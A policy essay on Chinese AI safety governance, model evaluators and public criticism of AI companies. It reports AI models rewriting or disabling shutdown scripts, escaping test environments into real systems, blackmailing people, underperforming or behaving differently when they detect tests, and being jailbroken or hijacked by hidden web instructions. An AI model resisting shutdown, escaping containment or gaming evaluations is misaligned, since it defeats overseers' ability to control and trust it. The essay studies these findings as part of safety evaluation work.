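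TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, turned from what AI might do to what models had already done. It describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. It attributes all this to "industry reports" without naming anyone. The first example closely resembles experiments on OpenAI's models that Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, published in 2025. The last matches a July 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI itself, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So the evidence came largely from abroad, and some of it probably came from a nonprofit.

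The drafters also warn that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. They call for work on shared norms for catastrophic risk. Yet in the same paragraph they name innovation as the "first priority", and they list foreign export controls among the safety risks. TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from research institutes and companies, and the text seems to include something that each contributor wanted.

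The Party press also took up the break-in at Hugging Face. On 24 July, a week after Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on human control, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong explains the incident using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up consuming the planet. The article cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Zhong concludes that the risk is real and blames America's market-led approach for the accident. The article took its ideas from foreign academics and its evidence from an American company, and no nonprofit was directly involved.

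*Qiushi*'s strongest warning, printed on 16 November, was Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It links an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a possible threat to human survival. The English phrase goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, long before any AI safety nonprofit existed. Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers take the Chinese term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

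The warning takes up one sentence of a long article. Deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons come before it, and much of the rest concerns poorer countries' lack of AI and the export controls of "individual countries". But *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage in a shorter extract on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake. The article appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, where the two discussed AI, so diplomacy may have been part of the reason for publishing it.

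By then the argument had spread beyond the original group. Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet censorship system, gave a talk on the subject at a conference on large models on 20 November. According to Guangming Online (2026), he argued that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious, because it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and try to get round it if its goal carries more weight than its constraints. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results, for weakening safety constraints. He proposed four limits: AI may plan but not rewrite its ultimate goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not expand its control over them in a self-sustaining loop, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. His examples of the danger were OpenAI's escaped agents and experiments in which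 AI blackmailed people.

Fang matters here because he comes from the security establishment, which has more power than the professors who started the discussion. He and Zhong Yan both illustrate the danger with an American company's failure, although a Chinese example was available by the time Fang spoke. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

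Some contributors to the Party press still reject this whole line of thought. In *Red Flag Manuscript*, another Party theory journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in June that AI is a tool of production with no will of its own. Yang wrote that panic about machines replacing humans comes from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. The two journals published opposite accounts about five months apart, which suggests that the Party had no settled position when Yang wrote and perhaps has no firm one now.

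### How much priority officials give it

Official acceptance of a risk can mean little if the risk is given low priority. In late 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, published a broad report on AI safety that accepted loss of control as a risk of human-level AI. The report ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter.

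There is a reasonable case for such a ranking, since officials have limited staff and fraud and cyberattacks hurt people now. But if preparation takes years, a danger that is unlikely next year may still deserve work today, and ranking by near-term likelihood will always postpone that work. CAICT also made its judgement before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents showed that a model could break out of a test and attack a real company. That makes "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend, even though it wasn't a permanent loss of control.

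Operational documents have also lagged behind the statements of principle. In September 2025, TC260 issued the second version of its framework and guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. The framework states a principle that applies to an escaped model, but the guidelines give officials little practical instruction for responding to one. The same issue of *AI Safety in China* describes a revision of cyberspace law that mentions AI but creates no new binding duties for developers. China's arms control white paper, published later that year, covered the danger of AI helping with dual-use chemicals, but not with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

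Rules for AI agents are the main sign that policy is moving, and the closest the government has come to instructing companies to act on the scientists' warning. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and reserve final decisions for the user, according to The Straits Times. These measures would be useful against everyday misbehaviour by agents such as office assistants, and may help with more serious failures.

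State Security Minister Chen Yixin ranks priorities differently in his September 2026 essay, which Lee calls an unusually comprehensive account of AI risk from China's security apparatus. The essay covers six categories of risk, beginning with political security. Chen fears that hostile forces will use synthetic video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also names advanced American models as a threat to China's critical infrastructure. His remedies are stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and domestic technology.

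The essay appeared in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration, the same regulator that guided TC260's framework that month, so the regulator can evidently hold both concerns at once. But Lee judges that the people worried about frontier risk have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The security agencies want control over information, while the industry and planning ministries want fast adoption. Under the government's "AI+" plan, the use of AI agents and smart devices is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. No ministry is dedicated to the risk of losing control of AI. CAICT's low ranking fits the interests of its parent ministry, although that doesn't prove that the ministry influenced it.

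### Risks and remedies the leadership has rejected

The history of how loss of control reached the research and policy agenda is encouraging for the institutions, but the risk was a neglected one. Yao and Xue never had to contradict a settled position, so this history can't show whether they could have continued after a refusal.

Calling for slower development would be closer to a real test, since the foreign ministry dismissed the American proposal in September 2026. The official and semi-official writers who discuss loss of control most openly all avoid doing so. Even before the dismissal, Zhong Yan insisted that China must never refuse to develop AI. Qing Yuan's article, which *Qiushi*'s website reprinted on 27 November, proposes safety red lines, early warning and emergency response, along with "reasonable room" for industry to experiment. It recommends that countries begin cooperating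 on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which may suggest that Qing Yuan does not expect an intelligence explosion soon.

Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a cyberspace security centre under the industry ministry, went somewhat further. Fan's *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026), published in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* on 5 November, openly discusses calls for a "pause". Fan takes neither side, arguing that those who want to move ahead and those who want to slow down are both disputing how capable AI should become, when they must first ask whether people can observe a general-purpose system, trace its actions and restrain it.

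Fan then rejects the idea that developers can build the system first and add protections later. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being monitored, and one that learns to exploit flaws in its training rewards may learn to exploit its supervisors too. Defenders also have to cover every path, because an attacker needs only one. Fan therefore makes reliable control a non-negotiable condition of deployment. Taken literally, this would delay the release of any powerful system that nobody knows how to control. It would not stop a company from training one, and a model can cause harm before release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

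A ministry researcher can thus defend part of the case for slowing down, provided the argument is about controllable technology and not about a pause. A skilful official might get a good deal of policy adopted this way. But nobody is left to argue directly that training itself should slow, as Huang Tiejun did when he signed the 2023 pause letter. The record since September 2026 is too short to show what would happen to a prominent scholar who made that argument now, and scholars may be silent partly because they disagree with the proposal.

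American nonprofits can call for a slowdown without fear of losing a state post, and they have kept doing so through years when most politicians ignored the idea. But they have had little success with their own government. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" the same month that Beijing dismissed them, and after meeting Xi he still intended to outpace China. The nonprofits' freedom to press a rejected proposal doesn't get it adopted, but it has some value because it keeps the proposal available for a later government.

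A new Chinese nonprofit would probably not have even that freedom, since it would lose official goodwill by campaigning against the foreign ministry's position. If it raised neglected dangers, it would be joining professors the leadership already listens to. The outside help that mattered in 2023 came from organisations outside Beijing's control, which could convene scientists and publish warnings without a Chinese ministry's permission. A domestic group could translate that work and bring it to officials, but it could not easily do the same work itself.

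## Testing models without depending on their developers

The Chinese officials and engineers who warned in 2026 about AI escaping human control took most of their evidence from American companies and foreign tests. Chinese institutions also test models, and some now look for the same dangers. Whether they can replace an evaluator like METR depends on who controls each step: choosing which danger to look for, getting access to the model, running the test, publishing the result, and making the developer act on it.

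### Tests by regulators and ministry institutes

Any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of 2025, 748 services had been registered (Sun 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). The company writes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages that explains where the training data came from, how the model performed on content tests, and what the company will do if the model produces forbidden output. A company that fails or skips registration can be removed from app stores, fined or forced to suspend its service.

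Regulators use this power mainly to control content. Their list of 31 risks has five categories: political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. None of these categories is about weapons or loss of control. The company also does much of the testing itself. The duty applies only to public services, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it.

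In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under the industry ministry, began work on an AI safety benchmark (a standard set of tests). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated stress tests and human reviewers will check for invented facts, leaked data and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

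The benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration rules. Its main use may therefore be to give companies a common way to meet requirements they already face. The centre invited companies to help build it. They know the technology well, but their involvement gives developers a say in which risks the test covers.

CAICT, the same ministry's better-known institute, has a more ambitious plan. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, with a new category for frontier safety that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies volunteer by registering their models. CAICT planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise results. But Concordia AI pointed out that the tests offered in the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. The first results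 were for AI agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

CAICT does publish unfavorable results about Chinese models. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also described an unnamed Chinese model whose harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it.

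However, CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, so customers can't tell which products to avoid and developers face no public pressure to fix the problems it finds. Anonymity probably helps CAICT find volunteers, since companies that expect embarrassing results can decline to be tested. CAICT has named a model at least once, when it and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive content.

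University researchers can also criticise a leading company's product by name. A group at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping. The flaw is far less serious than a catastrophic risk, but the group named R1 when DeepSeek was already one of China's most celebrated companies.

State bodies can act quickly on a security problem once they consider it urgent. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about certain versions. In March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw and published a fix. The standards committee drafted a guide to safe use, and CAICT's industry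 alliance tested cloud companies' systems.

No nonprofit could have mobilised so many organisations in a few weeks. But the warnings were about ordinary cybersecurity problems, and OpenClaw's creator is Austrian, so no one had to accuse a Chinese developer of making a dangerous product.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for many of the dangers that the registration rules leave out. In July 2025, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework written with Concordia AI. The framework uses red lines for outcomes that its authors consider intolerable and yellow lines for threat scenarios that could lead to them. Evaluators set these lines by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

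The results place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend its development or deployment until the risk is under control.

The laboratory applied this scheme to 18 Chinese, American and French models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports results for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In one cyber test, a model had to break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of text. In a biology test, it had to find errors in laboratory procedures, a skill that could make a weapon easier to build. The self-replication test checked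 whether an agent could copy itself and its software to another machine without human help.

No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, and only some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and it called for more detailed study.

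The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, on five of the seven risks. It expanded one set of cyber tests to 32 simulated environments. In separate hacking exercises, the models solved easy and moderately difficult problems but failed those that needed lengthy planning.

The update also reported that one defence, a training method, cut the shift in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62%. But telling agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working.

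The update did not include new biological or chemical results, even though the 2025 findings on those risks were the least certain. The cyber results were soon out of date, because the evaluation ended on 31 January and by July OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face. An evaluator that reports every seven months can easily miss a change of that size.

This is still serious work on catastrophic risk by a state laboratory. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the 2025 results as a sign that Chinese evaluators were moving closer to American and British ones in the risks they study and the methods they use. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software.

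Neither report lists the laboratory's own Intern series among the models tested. The laboratory thus avoided a conflict of interest, but the reports don't show how those models would have performed.

Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the 2026 report and chairs the national working group on AI safety standards. Because he holds both roles, good tests can reach the standards committee without a lobbying campaign. But his organisation also builds models, tests its competitors' models and helps set the standards for all of them. There is no sign that he has skewed the standards in favour of his laboratory's models, but an evaluator with no models of its own would be better placed to notice if someone did.

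### Concordia AI's monitoring and its paid test of DeepSeek

Concordia AI regularly repeats the tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform so readers can follow changes over time. The platform initially covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each field, Concordia gives a model a Risk Index based on both its dangerous abilities and its safeguards.

An early report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low throughout.

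Concordia reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the trends diverged in the first quarter of 2026, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers may have stronger incentives to work on misuse, because customers and officials quickly notice a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. Far fewer people notice an agent that resists being shut down, and the registration rules don't require testing for it.

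Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may explain part of this increase, since the new version was less than a month old.

In November, Concordia published a much closer study of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek had paid for the test. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two organisations agreed the payment in advance, and it did not depend on the findings. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the results. Concordia tested the model through an API, so it could send requests and read the answers but not look inside the model.

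Some of the findings were good for DeepSeek. The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five fields Concordia tested. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. With additional guardrails, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

Other results were less favorable. The model did better than humans on some biological tests and might help with laboratory work that has dangerous uses. Determined jailbreak attempts cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant tests without the additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. People who download the model can run it without those guardrails.

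DeepSeek's payment evidently did not prevent Concordia from publishing unwelcome results. But the model had been available since 13 August, according to the IT news report *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, and Concordia published its results 15 weeks later. That was too late to affect the release, though the results could inform users and help DeepSeek improve the next version.

Concordia has other ties to the industry. The same month, it published guidance on open-weight models, written with Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this guidance as a companion to a newer version of the framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Z.AI's GLM 5.3 was also one of the models that Concordia compared with DeepSeek's. None of this shows that Concordia softened a result, but a group that wants more work from developers has a reason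 to keep them happy. A developer that expects a terrible result is also unlikely to commission a test.

Fangcun AI, a smaller group in Beijing, had none of these ties when it tested a different DeepSeek model. Its core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or private access. Fangcun used the public API to run 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, and its findings were in the news 11 days after the model's release.

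The new model did better than earlier versions in several tests, including ones about blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. That rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Fangcun's 39% is close to Concordia's 40%. The models and test conditions differed, so this could be a coincidence, but the paid evaluator did not report a milder result than the unpaid one. Both groups also published findings that could embarrass one of China's best-known companies.

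### Models that recognise a test

Concordia and Fangcun both warned that the models often seemed to know they were being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory founded by Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, had reported the same problem in June 2026. It tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI with fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months the Chinese models went from almost no awareness of such tests to nearly the level of American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

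A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also treat the scenario as a story and do something it would not do to a real person. The shutdown results from Concordia and Fangcun may therefore be either too low or too high.

American and British evaluators have the same problem. Information about a model's internal activity or its behaviour in real use would help, but an evaluator with only an API can't get either. Access therefore matters more than it did when testers could take a model's answers at face value.

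### What outsiders can learn from open-weight models

Because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, evaluators can look inside them and attack their safeguards without asking the developer. Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a company's claims about its model and use the same tools as a real attacker.

Outside groups can also test Chinese models from abroad. In May 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in areas including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes those safeguards as brittle. A new Chinese nonprofit would therefore be another tester of models that Chinese and foreign groups can already examine.

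But some Chinese models are proprietary, including two of the eight in Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 report, Alibaba's Qwen3-max and ByteDance's Doubao. Outsiders can prompt these models through an API but can't examine their internals.

Testing after release is also too late to stop an unsafe model from being released, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found safety test results published at or before launch for only nine of 857 Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately. DeepSeek has reportedly run evaluations that it did not publish. These may have helped its engineers, but outsiders could not check them.

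Developers could give outsiders more time to test a model by releasing it in stages. A company might first offer an API, let evaluators look for serious problems, and publish the weights later. AI Safety in China noted a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. If the practice spread, groups like Fangcun could publish warnings early enough for people to act on them.

Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). A Chinese company could also use an unreleased model internally, and the registration rules would not require it to tell the authorities. The model could then escape during internal testing before any outsider knew it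 existed.

Developers usually keep their training data secret too, even when they publish the weights. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when just 1% to 5% of its training examples were faulty. An outsider might detect the dishonesty but would struggle to find its cause without seeing the data.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread, according to Concordia AI. To help fill this gap, they propose a permanent national centre that brings together companies, safety experts and regulators. They don't think open-source models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

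### How METR and Britain's institute compare

Western evaluators also depend on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded Z.AI and other leading companies, found that external reviews of their models were "far from independent".

METR obtained unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Using internal company data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR needed internal access for both findings because testing a released model could not have revealed them.

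But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

Concordia published its findings on DeepSeek's models without giving the company a veto, but it had only API access and could not see how DeepSeek develops them. A developer risks less by letting an evaluator publish freely when the evaluator has not seen confidential information.

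METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in public, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't show that METR caused the announcement. Anthropic still decided what METR could see, what readers could see, and how to respond.

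Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a closer comparison for CAICT. Neither can block a model's release, and AISI has the same conflict of interest as CAICT because its parent department is also responsible for growing Britain's technology industry.

UK AISI and CAICT differ more in what they test and publish. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers abilities including chemistry, biology, cyberattacks and working without supervision. It found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart also published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, identifying both models by name. CAICT could do the same while remaining part of its ministry, if the ministry let it name companies and enough companies still volunteered for testing.

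### Which steps Chinese evaluators control

The table covers the Chinese bodies and programmes that have produced results. The industry ministry's new benchmark was still being developed in July 2026.

| Evaluator | Who chooses the dangers | How it gets access | Who runs the tests | What the public sees | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration regime | Regulators | Companies must apply | Mainly the company | Which services have registered | Regulators and the company |
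| CAICT | CAICT | Companies volunteer | CAICT | Mostly anonymous results | The company |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory, with Concordia AI | It uses released models | The laboratory | Results for named models | The company |
| Concordia AI's platform | Concordia AI | It uses released models | Concordia AI | Results for named models | The company |
| Concordia AI's DeepSeek test | Concordia AI | DeepSeek commissions it | Concordia AI | Results for a named model | DeepSeek |
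| Fangcun AI | Fangcun AI | It uses the public API | Fangcun AI | Results for a named model | DeepSeek |

China has little need for a nonprofit to choose which catastrophic risks to test for or to run basic tests on released models. Shanghai AI Laboratory does both, and foreign groups can add to its work on open-weight models. China's model testing would gain more from a state body regularly testing for biological and chemical risks than from another general benchmark.

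State institutes are weaker at publishing their results. Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it tests, but CAICT usually doesn't. The most detailed criticism of DeepSeek came from Concordia and Fangcun, which are neither universities nor state institutes, although Fangcun's people come from Tsinghua. Their work suggests that independent groups in China still add to what universities and state institutes publish, and that the authorities tolerate at least some of this independent work.

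The most serious gap in testing is before release. Regulators can stop a public launch, but the tests they require mainly cover content. The groups that test for weapons and loss-of-control risks usually have to wait until a model launches, and they cannot make the developer do anything. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies Chinese AI governance, says the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an interview that ChinAI summarised, she said regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

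The government could close much of this gap by adding catastrophic risks to the tests that companies must pass before launch. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law that would go further by requiring developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophic loss of control throughout a model's life. Such a law could also cover models that companies use only internally. A new nonprofit could argue for these rules and check how well they worked.

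## Criticising AI companies in public

A developer can ignore a bad test result unless ignoring it has consequences. Nonprofits, journalists and professors can't threaten penalties as regulators can, so they name the company, show what it did wrong, and hope that someone with more power responds. Customers may switch to a rival, employees may object or resign, a court may order a remedy, and officials may investigate.

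Some of this criticism is about a product, such as a chatbot that leaks data or an agent that interferes with files its user told it to leave alone. The company can often respond with a patch. Acting on criticism of its policy on catastrophic risk takes much more. A critic may argue that a developer should stop training larger models until it can control them, or should not publish weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that agreed might lose months of work and fall behind its rivals. Chinese bodies criticise products fairly often, but they seldom criticise a named Chinese developer's policy on catastrophic risk.

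### Western campaigns and their results

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade the leading developers on how they assess risks, what they disclose, and whether they have a plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. In July 2025 the experts failed both Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Z.AI. In the December 2025 edition, those two and Alibaba, which was new to the index, received grades in the D range. No company from any country scored above a C+.

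The institute warned in the July edition that its criteria reward voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies have less need to police themselves because the state regulates them. A company could fix every problem its regulator raised and still get a D if it didn't disclose the fixes. The Chinese companies' grades rose between the two editions, but there is no evidence that they changed their conduct because of the index.

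Companies can ignore a grade more easily than a lawsuit. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. By early December, less than four weeks later, the case had drawn publicity but the court had not ordered any remedy.

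Chinese campaigners have no obvious way to bring such a case. The Supreme People's Court's September ruling on liability may help someone sue for damages after an accident, but that is very different from asking a judge to stop a company from building something.

Employees can criticise work that outsiders never see. Zhang describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 spread fear of AI through mainstream American society. By December, according to Thorbecke, Anthropic and OpenAI were facing pressure from employees who reportedly thought unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely. A company can't easily dismiss such complaints as uninformed or replace the employees who make them.

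American critics can name a company, attack its whole strategy and go to court. None of these efforts has stopped frontier development in the United States, and the companies have mostly carried on. A Chinese institution would need the same freedom to match that record, but it would not need to achieve very much.

### Chinese criticism of products

CAICT habitually hides the names of models that do badly, which limits its force as a critic. Its published results also narrowed for a time. Concordia AI notes that in 2025 CAICT reported only on invented facts and the security of coding models, although its 2024 programme had covered more.

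The police also withhold the names of AI companies they criticise. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that more than 60% of the AI companies it had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 AI services had also failed to apply the cybersecurity protections the state requires. Faisal (2026) points out in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that the bureau named no company and did not say how many it had inspected. A business that buys AI services therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether its own supplier mishandles data.

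Concordia AI and Fangcun AI do name models. When Fangcun reported in October that a new DeepSeek model often disabled the software meant to shut it down, AsiaOne called the report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. According to Fangcun, in the week after its release the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models.

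Fangcun publicly criticised DeepSeek for a documented failing, and the criticism reached a large audience. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and there is no public sign that customers left or officials intervened. Public criticism in the West often has no visible effect either.

The most prominent Chinese criticism of an AI product in 2026 came from the state, which warned about the agent OpenClaw. The national computer emergency team was worried about leaked data, malicious plug-ins and the agent misunderstanding what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Chinese users call the agent a lobster), which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

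These warnings reached far more people than a technical report normally would. Concordia AI reports that posts about the manual passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* article about the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. A team from Tsinghua University and Ant Group also published a framework for securing the agent, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing it.

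Chinese institutions can thus criticise an AI product loudly, quickly and with technical skill. But OpenClaw was foreign. The agencies also mostly told users and cloud providers how to run it safely, and did not ask anyone to stop building agents.

### Criticism of how companies handle catastrophic risk

The Western newsletter Transformer offers an example of a direct attack on a Chinese company's policy. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* praised the model's performance but criticised the company for apparently doing no safety testing before release. The article conceded that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private. Its complaint was about the company's decision to release a powerful open-weight model without showing that it had checked for danger, rather than about particular flaws in the model.

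Chinese scholars make related arguments without naming a company. Academics at the China University of Political Science and Law warned in 2026 that AI risks are changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They called for emergency procedures and for rules on who is accountable when an extreme risk materialises. Concordia AI reports that state media shared their article widely. Such work may influence a future law, but it puts no pressure on any particular developer in the meantime, because each can assume the criticism is aimed at others.

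Some researchers come closer to public criticism by testing leading models for signs of loss of control. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of loss of control were already present and measurable. A critic could use this evidence against a company's release policy, though reporting it falls short of saying that the company should have held the model back.

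State media are bolder about American companies. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a *Global Times* report that the state news site Guangming Online carried on 10 September. The report relayed a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A similar warning from DeepSeek employees about DeepSeek would be a much better test of what state media will print.

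The best-known Chinese employee to speak out so far is Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who stopped partway through a passage about communism because of the censors. He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match his work within a year. In his September 2026 post, he said that if he slacked off, or even sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies would build the same thing and end his career anyway.

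Liu's post is a bleak account of an industry that includes his employer, DeepSeek, but he directed his anger at Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models to everyone.

According to Zhang, the post was still online five days later. DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it, and the state-owned financial outlet Yicai was among those that covered it sympathetically. This shows that an employee of a famous Chinese laboratory can publicly describe the AI race as self-destructive, at least when foreigners get most of the blame, but not that he could have criticised DeepSeek's releases. Liu admires open release, which worries people who fear that terrorists will misuse a powerful model, and most people who replied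 to his post agreed with him. Chinese engineers may rarely criticise open release because they believe in it.

### Who checks the companies' promises

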